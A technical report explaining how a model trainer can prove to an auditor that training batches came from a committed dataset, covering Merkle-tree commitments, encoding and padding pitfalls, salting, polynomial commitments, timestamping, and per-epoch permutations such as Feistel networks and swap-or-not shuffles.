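# Proving that training batches were drawn from a committed dataset

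## What has to be proved about a training batch

A proof of training data lets the developer of a machine-learning model convince an outsider of what data went into the model. One way to build such a proof is to verify each batch, the small portion of data a model learns from at one time. Before training, the developer publishes a short fingerprint of the whole dataset and fixes a rule for the order in which training will use the data. Afterwards, the developer proves that each batch came from the fingerprinted dataset and was used at the point the rule specified. This report calls the developer the trainer and the outsider who checks the proof the auditor. Cryptographers call them the prover and the verifier.

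### Records, batches, steps and epochs

A model's behaviour depends on its weights, millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts little by little. The dataset is a list of records. For an image classifier a record is a picture with its label; for a language model it is usually a stretch of text of fixed length, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). The trainer takes a batch of records, measures the model's average error on them, and moves the weights so as to reduce it. One such move is a step. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, write it as

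Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ − η · gᵢ

Here Wᵢ₋₁ and Wᵢ are the weights before and after the step. The gradient gᵢ is the direction in which the average error on the batch grows fastest, and the learning rate η is a small number that sets how far the weights move. The batch affects the result only through gᵢ. Many optimizers also keep running averages of earlier gradients, so repeating a step requires these averages as well as the weights.

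An epoch is one full pass over the dataset. Image models often train for many epochs, while a language model may not finish one. For example, the main test run in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) took 18,000 steps of 491,520 tokens each and ended just short of a full epoch.

A toy dataset is easier to follow. Take 12 records, numbered 0 to 11, and a batch size of 3, which gives four steps per epoch. Suppose that the agreed order for the first epoch is 7, 0, 5, 10, 3, 8, 1, 6, 11, 4, 9, 2. The batches are then:

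| Step | Records in the batch |
|---|---|
| First | 7, 0, 5 |
| Second | 10, 3, 8 |
| Third | 1, 6, 11 |
| Fourth | 4, 9, 2 |

This dataset's fingerprint is a Merkle root, the single value at the top of a tree that combines the records in pairs. The tree is simplest when the number of leaves is a power of two, so the trainer adds four dummy leaves to the 12 real ones to make 16.

### Hashes, commitments and proofs

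The fingerprint rests on a cryptographic hash function, which turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). Changing one letter of the input gives an unrecognisably different output, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output. Publishing the hash of a dataset therefore commits the trainer to that dataset. The commitment is binding because the trainer cannot later produce a different dataset with the same hash.

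A binding commitment can still reveal its data, because anyone who can guess a record can hash the guess and compare it with the commitment. A commitment that reveals nothing about the data is called hiding. The usual way to make one is to add a random string, the salt, before hashing: c = H(B ‖ ω), where B is the data, ω is the salt and ‖ joins the two end to end. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), an auditing system for outsourced training, commits to the details of each step in this form with a 256-bit salt.

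Sometimes the trainer can open a commitment by handing over the data for the auditor to hash. If the data or the weights must stay secret, the trainer needs a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the auditor that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the private data. Many proof systems work on arithmetic, so the trainer must first write the computation as a circuit, a set of equations over a finite field (whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime). *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the general form. The circuit C takes a public input x, such as a dataset commitment, and a private input w, called the witness, such as the records themselves. The trainer proves that it knows a w for which C(x, w) = 0.

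Each equation is a constraint. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses one, for example, to prove that c is the larger of two numbers a and b. The equation (c − a)(c − b) = 0 forces c to equal one of them, and two more checks, that c − a and c − b both lie between 0 and a fixed limit, rule out the smaller. Hashing a record and computing a gradient each require very many small conditions like these, and the number of constraints is the usual measure of how much computation a proof takes.

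The proof system must be complete, meaning that an honest trainer can produce a proof that passes, and sound, meaning that a false statement passes with only negligible probability. *ZKBoost* (2026), a protocol for models made of decision trees, requires knowledge soundness, which means that whoever produces a valid proof must know a suitable dataset. This requirement matters because a hash is far shorter than the data behind it, so for almost any 256-bit value some matching input exists in principle. A proof that such an input merely exists would be worth very little.

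The soundness error is the probability that a false claim passes. A good cryptographic proof makes it small enough to ignore. Checks that take less work leave a larger error. For example, if exactly one of the four toy steps is false, an auditor who picks one step at random and checks it perfectly will miss the false step three times out of four, a soundness error of 75%.

### Who wants such a proof

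A publisher who suspects that a model was trained on its copyrighted books must persuade the developer to open its data and weights to a third party. Developers treat both as trade secrets. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues also point out that a third party acceptable to both sides is hard to find and that the audit is often too expensive.

Regulators mostly rely on what developers tell them about training. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, published by Tech Policy Press, reported that some companies had offered only a paragraph or two while the European Commission could not yet enforce the requirement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores AI developers annually, gave them an average of 40 out of 100, down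 from 58 the year before, and training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly included companies. Even a fuller summary would still be a self-report. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang argued in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that no technical means existed to check what trainers of the largest models claim about their runs. Choi and colleagues had earlier raised the same concern about states, which may not believe each other's accounts of military AI.

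Another case is outsourced training, where a client hands over a dataset and instructions, pays, and gets back a set of weights. Xia and colleagues list ways a dishonest provider might cheat, such as skipping training steps, shrinking batches, starting from a cheaper base model or adding its own data. Providers usually supply a curve showing the error falling during training, but a plausible curve doesn't rule out any of these.

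A benchmark score means little if the model saw the test questions during training. Liu and Sharma designed the system in *Training Witnesses* (2026) largely for readers of research papers, who could otherwise check an expensive training run only by repeating it. The system handles two queries, one for whether a given sample was in the training data and one for whether it was absent.

The buyer wants to know that certain data went in, which proofs about individual batches establish directly. The publisher and the benchmark reader mostly want to know that certain data stayed out. That is harder to prove, because the auditor also has to know that the proved batches were the only ones, and then has to search them.

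### From proof-of-learning to language models

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning in March 2021. The trainer saves intermediate weights and a list of which records went into which batch, and the auditor re-runs a selection of steps. They were concerned with disputes over model ownership and dishonest workers in distributed training, so forgery only had to take at least as much work as training. In 2023, Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data, which should hold against a trainer who uses any feasible amount of computation to cheat, though they describe their tools as heuristics. *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (Garg, Goel and colleagues, September 2023) defined a version that keeps the data and model secret, and implemented it for logistic regression, a very simple kind of model. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended such proofs to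 image classifiers and small recommender systems in 2024. Protocols for language models arrived in 2025, first for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers the computation of a step, and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) adds a dataset commitment and a checkable rule for choosing batches. Much of the work in 2026 returned to re-running steps. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee can rebuild the batch schedule of an outsourced run from public commitments. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released a language model with 1.6 billion weights, and outsiders can repeat any step of its training bit for bit. Liu and Sharma tested their records on training runs for models with up to 2 billion weights. For the largest models, there is so far a design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, who estimate that a deployable proof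 of concept would take about 36 months.

### Five claims in one sentence

These protocols have similar names but prove different things. A trainer's statement that "we trained this model on this dataset" contains five claims, and some can be true while others are false.

1. Membership: each record in the batch belongs to the committed dataset.
2. Order: the batch is the one that the agreed order prescribes for that step.
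3. Update: the trainer computed the change in the weights from that batch.
4. No other updates: nothing else changed the weights before, between or after the declared steps.
5. Release: the weights that the trainer publishes or offers as a service are the ones with which training ended.

The second step of the toy run should use records 10, 3 and 8. Replacing record 8 with an outside text would violate the membership claim, but using record 3 three times would not, because record 3 is in the committed dataset. If membership were the only requirement, a trainer could commit to twelve records and train on just one of them for the whole run. A trainer who controls the order of the records can also manipulate training more subtly. Choi and colleagues describe attacks in which the trainer arranges genuine records so that the updates push the weights towards a target chosen in advance.

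Suppose the trainer presents records 10, 3 and 8 and correctly proves their membership and order. The update could still have come from something else, and a tamper-proof log would not reveal it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026), a proposal for pricing training data, includes such a log. The log hashes each entry together with the previous entry's hash, so nobody can alter an old entry unnoticed. The auditor recomputes the dataset commitment, replays the hash chain, compares the first and last weights with the expected ones, and checks that the reported results are consistent with the entries. None of these checks recomputes an update, so a trainer who writes consistent false entries from the beginning can pass all four.

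Checking each declared step on its own does not reveal extra updates. If the trainer carries out all four toy steps correctly but adds a fifth, on a pirated book, between the second and the third, every declared step still passes, because the third is computed correctly from the weights it started with. Xia and colleagues make the general point that a corrupted state can carry forward while every later step remains valid. The auditor therefore has to compare the weights at the end of the second step with those at the start of the third. The auditor must also check the weights at the start of the run, since a trainer could present the finished weights as the starting point and claim that almost no training was necessary. Choi and colleagues mention that trick, and they concede that their own tests would miss a modest amount of undeclared data confined to a few stretches of the run.

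Finally, a trainer can train one model as required and release another. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues guard against part of this by committing to the final weights and hashing them again inside each later proof about the model. However, this commitment doesn't show how the weights were produced. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, call their system a proof of training, but it proves how well a committed model performs on texts that the auditor picks after the commitment. They deliberately left out the training steps because the work of proving them grows with the length of the run. Their proof can support a claim about the model's abilities, but it gives at most a hint about the training data. The auditor can ask for the model's error on a particular text, and a very small error is a common sign that the model has memorized it. This doesn't establish which records the trainer used.

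Membership and order are the core of the subject because they are the claims about the batch itself. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for computing in general, separating trust in a program's input from trust that the output came from that program and input. How useful a proof of membership and order is depends on what is also proved about the update, the absence of other updates and the release. Without proof of the update, the auditor knows only that the trainer looked up the right records at the right time. If the update is proved but extra updates are still possible, a buyer can be satisfied that the model learned from the purchased data, but a publisher learns almost nothing about whether its books were left out.

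## Committing to the dataset with a Merkle root

A Merkle root commits the trainer to the whole dataset and lets the trainer prove that individual records belong to it. A single hash of the dataset would be the same length and would also bind the trainer, but the auditor would have to hash the whole dataset to check one record.

### Building the tree and checking a path

The trainer writes each record as a string of bytes in an agreed format and hashes the string to get a leaf. It then hashes neighbouring leaves in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one value remains. The trainer publishes this value, the root.

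The IETF, which sets technical standards for the internet, defines such a tree for Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs of website certificates. Its two hashing rules work equally well for training data:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ record)

inner node = H(0x01 ‖ left child ‖ right child)

The codes 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes that keep leaves and inner nodes apart.

The toy dataset has records 0 to 11, plus dummy leaves at positions 12 to 15. Hashing in pairs turns the 16 leaves into eight nodes, then four, two and one. Write Lᵢ for the leaf at position i and N(4–7) for the node above leaves 4 to 7, so that the root is N(0–15). To open record 5, the trainer hands over the record and a Merkle path of four hashes: L₄, N(6–7), N(0–3) and N(8–15). The auditor hashes the record to get L₅ and works upwards:

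| Bit of the position | Hash from the trainer | Side | The auditor computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L₄ | left | N(4–5) = H(0x01 ‖ L₄ ‖ L₅) |
| 0 | N(6–7) | right | N(4–7) = H(0x01 ‖ N(4–5) ‖ N(6–7)) |
| 1 | N(0–3) | left | N(0–7) = H(0x01 ‖ N(0–3) ‖ N(4–7)) |
| 0 | N(8–15) | right | N(0–15) = H(0x01 ‖ N(0–7) ‖ N(8–15)) |

The auditor uses the record's position to order each pair of hashes. Position 5 is 0101 in binary, and the auditor reads it from the right, one bit per level of the tree. A 1 means the hash supplied by the trainer goes on the left, and a 0 means it goes on the right. If the final hash equals the published root, the auditor accepts record 5.

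The trainer could open position 5 to two different records only by finding a collision, which is a pair of different inputs with the same hash. Both calculations would have to end at the same root. Going down from the root, there must be some level where the inputs differ but the output is the same, because otherwise the two records would be identical. Nobody knows how to find a collision for a good hash function.

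Doubling the dataset adds one hash to each path. Since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion, each path in a dataset of a billion records has 30 hashes, or 960 bytes with SHA-256. The trainer builds this tree once, using about two billion hash computations.

### What the auditor has to know about the tree

The collision argument assumes that the auditor knows the tree's shape and that each string in the tree can be read in only one way. Several small rules ensure both.

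The format must give each record exactly one encoding, and no two records may share an encoding. If the format simply joins a text to its label, the text "12" with label 3 and the text "1" with label 23 both become "123", so the trainer could commit to one and later open the other without finding a hash collision. Writing each field's length in front of it removes the ambiguity. A record with several valid encodings causes a different problem. Unicode has two byte sequences for é, so a publisher who hashes its own copy of a text may get a different leaf from the trainer's even though the two copies look the same on screen.

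Without the prefixes, the trainer could pass off an inner node as a leaf. N(4–5) would be the hash of the 64 bytes L₄ ‖ L₅, computed exactly as the leaf for a 64-byte record would be. The trainer could present those 64 bytes as a record, with N(6–7), N(0–3) and N(8–15) as its path, and the auditor would compute the right root. The trainer could also do the reverse by including a 64-byte "record" that is really the hashes of two hidden records, then later opening the hidden records one level further down.

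Bitcoin commits to the transactions in each block with a Merkle tree that has no such prefixes. Lerner (2018), in *Leaf Node Weakness in Bitcoin Merkle Tree Design*, estimated that an attack would cost about $3 million. The attack is difficult mostly because the 64 bytes must also form a valid transaction, so a lax validity check makes it far cheaper. *Revisiting Bitcoin's Merkle Tree Security* (2025) describes such a case in Core Chain, a blockchain that relies on Merkle proofs from Bitcoin and had more than $500 million at stake. Only four of the 64 bytes needed particular values, so about one random attempt in four billion would succeed, although the attacker also had to predict another transaction in the block. Training data is easier to attack than either blockchain because a trainer can commit to any 64 bytes and claim they are text.

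Publishing the number of records along with the root is a second defence. The auditor then knows that every path in the toy tree has four hashes and rejects any path with three or five. Bitcoin Optech's *Merkle tree vulnerabilities* lists the same remedy for programs that check single transactions.

The count also matters because datasets of different lengths can share a root under a bad padding rule. Bitcoin's rule pairs the last node with a copy of itself when a level of the tree has an odd number of nodes. Voight (2012) showed in *Full Disclosure* that the lists a, b, c and a, b, c, c have the same root under this rule, and that the flaw affects every length that isn't a power of two. In the toy case, 12 leaves become six nodes and then three, and N(8–11) is paired with itself, so the root is the same as for a 16-record dataset in which records 8 to 11 appear twice. After training, the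 trainer could claim to have committed to either dataset.

In Bitcoin, an attacker could send a computer on the network a block with duplicated transactions. The computer would reject the block, record its hash as invalid, and then reject the genuine block, which had the same hash. Developers fixed this in 2012, but Bitcoin Optech notes that a variant returned to the software in 2016 and that developers found another in 2023.

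The IETF tree needs no padding. It splits the list at the largest power of two below its length, so the number of records alone determines the tree's shape. With 12 records, the tree has one subtree of eight and one of four. Record 5 still has a path of four hashes, with N(8–11) in place of N(8–15), while record 9's path has only three.

A full tree is easier to handle in a circuit because all its paths are the same length. A trainer who pads the tree to fill it should give the dummy leaves a fixed value and their own prefix. Anyone can then compute N(12–15) and use two more hashes, N(8–11) and N(0–7), to check that it is under the root. Without that check, positions 12 to 15 could hold four real records that the published count leaves out. The auditor should also refuse to open any position from 12 upwards.

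The auditor must work out the left and right sides from the record's position instead of accepting them from the trainer. Otherwise, a valid path shows that a record is in the tree, but not where. Some software sorts each pair of hashes before combining them, so it doesn't need to track left and right. This still proves membership, but swapping a node's two children leaves the root unchanged. In the unpadded toy tree, 1,024 different numberings of the same 12 records would share one root. Because the agreed training order refers to records by number, a trainer could change the order by choosing the numbering afterwards.

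### Salting the leaves

The path for record 5 contains L₄, the hash of its neighbour. If record 4 is easy to guess, such as a phone number or a one-word medical answer, the path can expose a record that nobody asked to see. A salt in each leaf prevents this:

leaf = H(0x00 ‖ salt ‖ record)

Each record needs its own salt because opening a record reveals its salt, and a shared salt would then no longer protect the other records. Instead of storing a billion salts, the trainer can derive each one from a secret key and the record's position. Someone who learns one salt still can't compute the others. All salts should have the same length, say 256 bits, so that the trainer can't later move bytes across the boundary between salt and record.

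Published designs do not always salt the hashes of training data. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues require a hiding commitment to the data, but they suggest implementing it by publishing hashes, and they describe a salt only for the model weights. The leaf formula of Akgül and colleagues has no salt. In one mode of their system, the trainer reveals the Merkle paths for each batch, which would leak any record short enough to guess. In the other mode, the trainer avoids this leak by proving the paths in zero knowledge.

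Salting prevents a publisher from hashing its own copy of an article and finding the result among the leaves on its own. It also hides duplicates, because two copies of the same record get different leaves. Both kinds of search need the trainer's cooperation.

### What a leaf should contain

The Merkle tree can commit to a language model's training text at any stage of its preparation. The trainer collects raw documents, filters and cleans them, converts them to tokens, and usually packs the tokens into fixed-length sequences. One sequence may hold the end of a news article and the beginning of a recipe.

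If each leaf is a packed sequence, an auditor can check a batch simply by hashing its sequences and following their Merkle paths to the root. But this shows only that the trainer had committed to those token numbers, not which book they came from or whether the cleaning step changed the text. If each leaf is a raw document, a publisher can recognise its book, but the proof for every batch must also show that tokenising and packing turned those documents into those sequences. Using tokenised documents as leaves is a compromise. Packing only joins and cuts lists of tokens, which is fairly easy to prove, but the step from text to tokens remains unproved.

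Waiwitlikhit and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own system. In their example of auditing Twitter's recommendations, the auditor also needs to be convinced that the input data is valid and was preprocessed correctly. They suggest using general-purpose proof systems to check the preprocessing. An option that takes less computation is to publish two roots, one for raw documents and one for packed sequences, and to list in each packed leaf the documents it came from. Tokenising a document with the same software always produces the same tokens, so the auditor could pick some sequences, ask for the documents behind them, rerun the tokeniser and compare the results. This reveals the chosen documents and leaves the rest unchecked.

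In *Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025), the data are traffic recordings, and each leaf combines an identifier, the label, a hash of the sound file and a hash of the features computed from that file. The root fixes which features go with which file, but it doesn't prove that the features were derived correctly. Dahme's experiments also show why labels belong in the leaf. Relabelling 48 trucks as cars, 0.5% of the dataset, made a classifier mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Checking the data against a root computed before the relabelling would reveal the change, but a root computed afterwards would commit the trainer to the false labels.

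The leaf in Verifiable Fine-Tuning, the October 2025 system of Akgül and colleagues, carries more about where the data came from:

leaf = H(example ‖ label ‖ metadata)

The metadata covers the record's source, its licence and a hash that identifies the preprocessing code. The trainer also commits to the hash of a separate manifest, which lists the sources, the rules for which data is eligible and the rule for choosing batches. An auditor can ask for proof that every record in a batch has a permissive licence in its metadata. This is useful if the trainer is honest but careless, but a dishonest trainer can commit to a false licence. Similarly, identifying the preprocessing code doesn't prove that the trainer ran it. The formula also joins three fields without showing where each one ends, so an implementation would have to include each field's length.

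ZkAudit, the 2024 system of Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, uses a simpler leaf, a commitment to an example and its label. The trainer sorts these commitments in lexicographic (dictionary) order and posts the whole list. Since hashes look random, sorting prevents the trainer from choosing how the records are numbered. Everyone can see how many records there are, so padding causes no trouble. For a billion records, though, the list would take up 32 gigabytes, compared with 32 bytes for a root.

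Salts partly undo the benefit of sorting. A trainer who chooses the salts can keep trying new ones until a record lands where the trainer wants it. Moving a specific record to the front of a list of N takes about N attempts, each requiring one hash, which is feasible even for a billion records.

Neither leaf design establishes that the data is genuine. In *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025), an authority such as a hospital vouches for the data by building the tree over its own records and signing the root together with a description of the dataset. The auditor then knows who vouches for the data, but by design ZKPROV doesn't prove the individual training steps.

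### Merkle trees and polynomial commitments

A Merkle tree is a vector commitment, which is a commitment to a numbered list that the trainer can open one position at a time. The main alternative is KZG, a polynomial commitment named after Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg. KZG openings are the same size however long the list is.

The trainer hashes each record to a number dᵢ and finds the polynomial f, of degree below N, for which f(i) = dᵢ at every position i. KZG also needs public parameters g, g^α, g^(α²) and so on, where g is a point on an elliptic curve and α is a secret number that nobody may know. Namazi and colleagues set out the steps. From the parameters, the trainer can compute the commitment C = g^f(α) without knowing α. To show that position z holds the value y, it computes

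q(X) = (f(X) − y) / (X − z)

This division leaves no remainder only if f(z) really is y. The proof is the single curve point π = g^q(α). The auditor checks that

e(C / g^y, g) = e(π, g^(α − z))

where e is a pairing, a function that makes it possible to multiply exponents without seeing them. The equation holds if f(α) − y = q(α) · (α − z), which is the division written as a multiplication.

| | Merkle tree | KZG |
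|---|---|---|
| Proof for one record in a billion | 30 hashes, 960 bytes | One curve point, typically 48 bytes |
| Setup | None | About a billion public parameters, made from a secret |
| New commitment after changing one record | About 30 hashes | One curve calculation |
| Security depends on | The hash function | The hash function, elliptic curves and the setup |

The setup is the weak point because anyone who knows α can open any position to any value. Many people therefore create the parameters together, each adding some randomness and then destroying it, and the result is secure if at least one of them is honest. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues used parameters from a procedure with more than 75 participants. They also mention the inner-product argument, a polynomial commitment that needs no secret but has larger proofs.

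Efficient updates are more useful between versions of a dataset than during a training run, when the commitment must stay fixed. Namazi and colleagues chose a variant called Reckle Trees, which handles many changes at once, because hospitals keep adding patient records. With an ordinary tree, the trainer can also prove that a new version only added records. If the trainer had earlier published a root for records 0 to 7, the one extra hash N(8–11) would prove that the 12-record tree begins with the same eight records. Under the IETF standard, such a proof needs at most 31 hashes for a billion records.

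For a plain commitment to the data, avoiding a trusted setup is well worth the 960 bytes. KZG is more attractive when the trainer has to prove something about totals, such as that an epoch stayed within its limit on records in each language. Akgül and colleagues combine the two, using a Merkle tree for the records and a vector commitment for the counters that track these limits.

### Dating the root and choosing a hash that lasts

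The trainer has to publish the root before training, somewhere it can't alter later. Otherwise, it could build the tree after training over whatever data looks best. Akgül and colleagues propose a notary that records the dataset root before training, together with hashes of the starting weights and the manifest. Dahme suggests an append-only log, such as git, Certificate Transparency or a blockchain. Git is the weakest of these because a repository's owner can rewrite its history unless other people hold copies.

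A timestamp proves that a root existed by a certain date, but a trainer could timestamp roots for a thousand datasets and, after the run, reveal whichever one suited it. To prevent this, the trainer should declare which run a root belongs to before the run starts, in a place where the auditor can see every root it has declared. Even then, the timestamp doesn't prove that training hadn't already begun.

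The hash function has to stay secure for as long as anyone might dispute the training data, which could be many years. The danger is greatest if the trainer can find collisions when making the commitment, because it could then commit to a harmless record and keep a different one with the same hash to swap in later. If collisions become possible only after the commitment, the trainer has to match a hash that is already fixed, which is harder. Researchers can produce collisions for the old hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, but nobody has a practical way to match a given hash in either. A collision attack discovered later is therefore mainly a danger to new commitments and to old ones whose dates are in doubt.

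Finding a SHA-256 collision by brute force takes about 2¹²⁸ attempts on ordinary computers. Akgül and colleagues recommend hash functions such as Poseidon, which need far fewer constraints in a circuit. These functions are much younger than SHA-256, so cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in them.

The auditor also has to consider attacks that only the trainer knows about. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These are two of the companies an auditor would most want to bind with a commitment. The companies named no algorithms and are withholding their methods, so the announcement doesn't show whether hash functions are affected. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate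 threat to the public'* (2026), published the next day, took the announcement as a strong sign that no general collapse of cryptography is imminent.

The available hints suggest that the problem does not lie in hash functions. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that it concerns anything using RSA or elliptic curves (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That would threaten KZG and the signatures in ZKPROV, but not a Merkle tree. Anthropic and OpenAI also said that the US government's post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those standards, SLH-DSA, consists almost entirely of hashing. This is only weak reassurance, because SLH-DSA was designed not to rely on collision resistance, which a dataset commitment needs.

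Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to switch algorithms matters more than faith in any one of them. For a dataset, the trainer can publish two roots from the start, built with unrelated hash functions such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. Swapping a record would then require a pair of records that collide under both functions. If one function later looks weak, the trainer can build a new tree over the same data with a stronger one and timestamp the new root while the old one is still trustworthy. Someone has to check both roots against the full dataset to confirm that they commit to the same data, so the trainer must keep the data and every salt.

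## Fixing the order of the data with one permutation per epoch

A Merkle root fixes the records and their numbers, but not the order in which training uses them. The trainer and the auditor also need a rule that lets either of them compute the batch for any step.

### The index formula

The rule starts from the training seed s, a random value that the trainer commits to before training. How to stop the trainer from picking a convenient seed is a separate problem. For each epoch e, the trainer derives a key from the seed:

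Kₑ = PRF(s, e)

A PRF, or pseudorandom function, is a keyed function whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. The epoch key selects a permutation Pₑ, which is a reordering of the record numbers 0 to N − 1. If b is the batch size, record j of step t in epoch e is the one at position

Pₑ(t·b + j)

in the Merkle tree. Epochs, steps and places within a batch all count from 0.

The sum t·b + j is a position in that epoch's queue, and Pₑ maps it to a record number. In the toy dataset's first epoch, the second step has t = 1 and b = 3, so it uses positions 3, 4 and 5, which hold records 10, 3 and 8.

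Chua, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable DP-SGD*, define the same sampler with numbering from 1. They distinguish a persistent shuffle, which repeats one permutation in every epoch, from a dynamic shuffle, which draws a new one each time. The rule above is dynamic, but the order is still fixed for an auditor's purposes because the seed determines every epoch's order before the first epoch starts. In *OVIG*, for example, the client publishes the random seeds and the data ordering before the provider begins.

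### Shuffling the whole list

The standard algorithm for shuffling a list is Fisher–Yates. It swaps the last entry with one chosen at random from the whole list (possibly itself), then leaves that position fixed and repeats this on the remaining entries until it reaches the front. With truly random choices, every order is equally likely.

Another method is to give record i the pseudorandom key PRF(Kₑ, i) and sort the records by their keys. Two records may get the same key, so the sort needs a tie-break, such as putting the lower record number first. Among a billion records, 32-bit keys would produce more than a hundred million tied pairs, while with 128-bit keys a tie is practically impossible.

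With either method, the auditor would have to shuffle the entire dataset to check a single batch. A late swap in Fisher–Yates can still move a record, and a record's place in a sorted list depends on how many other keys are smaller.

This is only a nuisance on an ordinary computer. Madsen (2026), in *Making a Dataloader for Scale and Flexibility Without Compromises*, describes a data loader, the software that feeds records to training, for a language model with 8 billion weights. The training text has 1.1 trillion tokens, which make about 268 million sequences of 4,096 tokens each. Madsen found that fully shuffling the sequences' index numbers took about a minute and a gigabyte of memory. The burden is far greater in a circuit, because the trainer would have to prove the whole shuffle to justify one batch.

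Cryptographers call a shuffle oblivious if one can follow a single card through it without following many of the others. Feistel networks and the swap-or-not shuffle both have this property.

### A Feistel network worked by hand

A Feistel network splits a number's binary digits into a left half L and a right half R, then repeats a simple round:

new L = R

new R = L ⊕ F(R)

The symbol ⊕ means exclusive-or, which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. The round function F scrambles R in a way that depends on the key and the round. Anyone with the key can undo a round, because the new L is the old R, and applying ⊕ F(old R) to the new R cancels the first application and leaves the old L. Since every round is reversible, two different inputs never give the same output, so the network is a permutation whatever F is.

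The 12 toy records need four bits, two for each half. Suppose that the key for the second epoch gives these three round functions:

| R | F₁(R) | F₂(R) | F₃(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 01 | 10 |
| 01 | 10 | 10 | 00 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 | 01 |

F₂ gives 10 for two different inputs, so nobody could reverse it on its own, but this doesn't stop the network from being reversible. The first batch of the second epoch takes places 0, 1 and 2 in the queue:

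| Input | L and R at the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 00 00 | 00 00 | 00 01 | 01 00 | 4 |
| 1 | 00 01 | 01 10 | 10 11 | 11 11 | 15 |
| 15 | 11 11 | 11 00 | 00 10 | 10 11 | 11 |
| 2 | 00 10 | 10 01 | 01 00 | 00 11 | 3 |

Place 1 gives 15, but the dataset has no record 15, so the trainer puts 15 through the network again and gets 11. Repeating this until the output is in range is called cycle-walking. The batch is records 4, 11 and 3, and the order for the whole epoch is 4, 11, 3, 0, 10, 7, 1, 6, 9, 2, 8, 5.

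A walk always ends, because repeating a permutation eventually leads back to the starting number, which was in range. Two walks can't merge, because each number has only one predecessor, so the 12 walks together use each of the 16 four-bit numbers as an input at most once. The average is therefore at most 16/12, or about 1.33, evaluations per record. This key reaches that limit, with two evaluations each for places 1 and 3, three for place 6 and one for each of the other nine, for a total of 16.

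The auditor can also run the network backwards to find when training used a particular record. For record 11, this gives 15, which is out of range, so the auditor runs it backwards again from 15 and gets 1. Place 1 is in the first step of the epoch.

Two equal halves require an even number of bits, so the smallperm library rounds up to the next even number. The range can then be almost four times as large as the dataset. A dataset of exactly 1.1 trillion tokens, cut as in Madsen's example, has slightly more than 2²⁸ sequences, so it would need 30 bits and almost four evaluations per record on average. Madsen uses a generalised Feistel network that accepts a range of any size.

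Madsen considers five rounds plenty for ordinary shuffling and gives 8 to 16 as typical in cryptography. An audited run should use 8 to 16, because the trainer may have chosen the record numbers, and patterns in them can partly survive a shuffle with too few rounds.

### The swap-or-not shuffle

Hoang, Morris and Rogaway (2012), in *An Enciphering Scheme Based on a Card Shuffle*, introduced a method that works for any N without cycle-walking. Each round has a pseudorandom number k between 0 and N − 1. It pairs position X with the position

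X′ = k − X (mod N)

and a pseudorandom bit decides whether the two swap. With 12 records and k = 7, position 2 pairs with 5, and position 8 pairs with 11. The bit depends on the larger number in the pair, so both members of the pair get the same answer. To follow one record, the auditor computes only its partner and one bit in each round. Running the rounds in reverse order undoes the shuffle.

Swap-or-not needs many more rounds than a Feistel network. The security proof by Hoang and colleagues gives a useful bound from about 6 log₂ N rounds, which is 180 for a billion records. In their talk *An enciphering scheme based on a card shuffle*, Morris, Hoang and Rogaway give 340 rounds for a strong guarantee at that size. With 340 rounds, an attacker who looks up 100 million positions without the key has an advantage of less than one in ten billion in telling the shuffle from a truly random one.

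Ethereum, a blockchain, uses swap-or-not to assign its validators, the participants who vote on new blocks, to committees. Each committee is an unbroken slice of a shuffled list, as a batch is, and a small device can work out one committee without shuffling the whole list. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, a guide to Ethereum's design, the network uses 90 rounds for at most about 4.2 million validators. The guide describes this as roughly in line with the formula of Hoang and colleagues, but it uses a natural logarithm, which gives 92 rounds. Their paper uses base 2, which gives 132, so Ethereum uses fewer rounds than the proof requires.

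That shortfall isn't evidence of a practical weakness, but a much larger shortfall can be. During an audit, the security firm Least Authority found a bias in Ethereum's choice of validators, then discovered that its test had mistakenly used only 10 rounds. The bias no longer appeared at 90 rounds.

| Method | Can the auditor compute one position alone? | Work for one position among a billion |
|---|---|---|
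| Fisher–Yates | No | About a billion swaps |
| Sorting by keys | No | A billion keys and a sort |
| Feistel with cycle-walking | Yes | 8 to 16 rounds per evaluation, 1.07 evaluations on average |
| Swap-or-not | Yes | 340 rounds |

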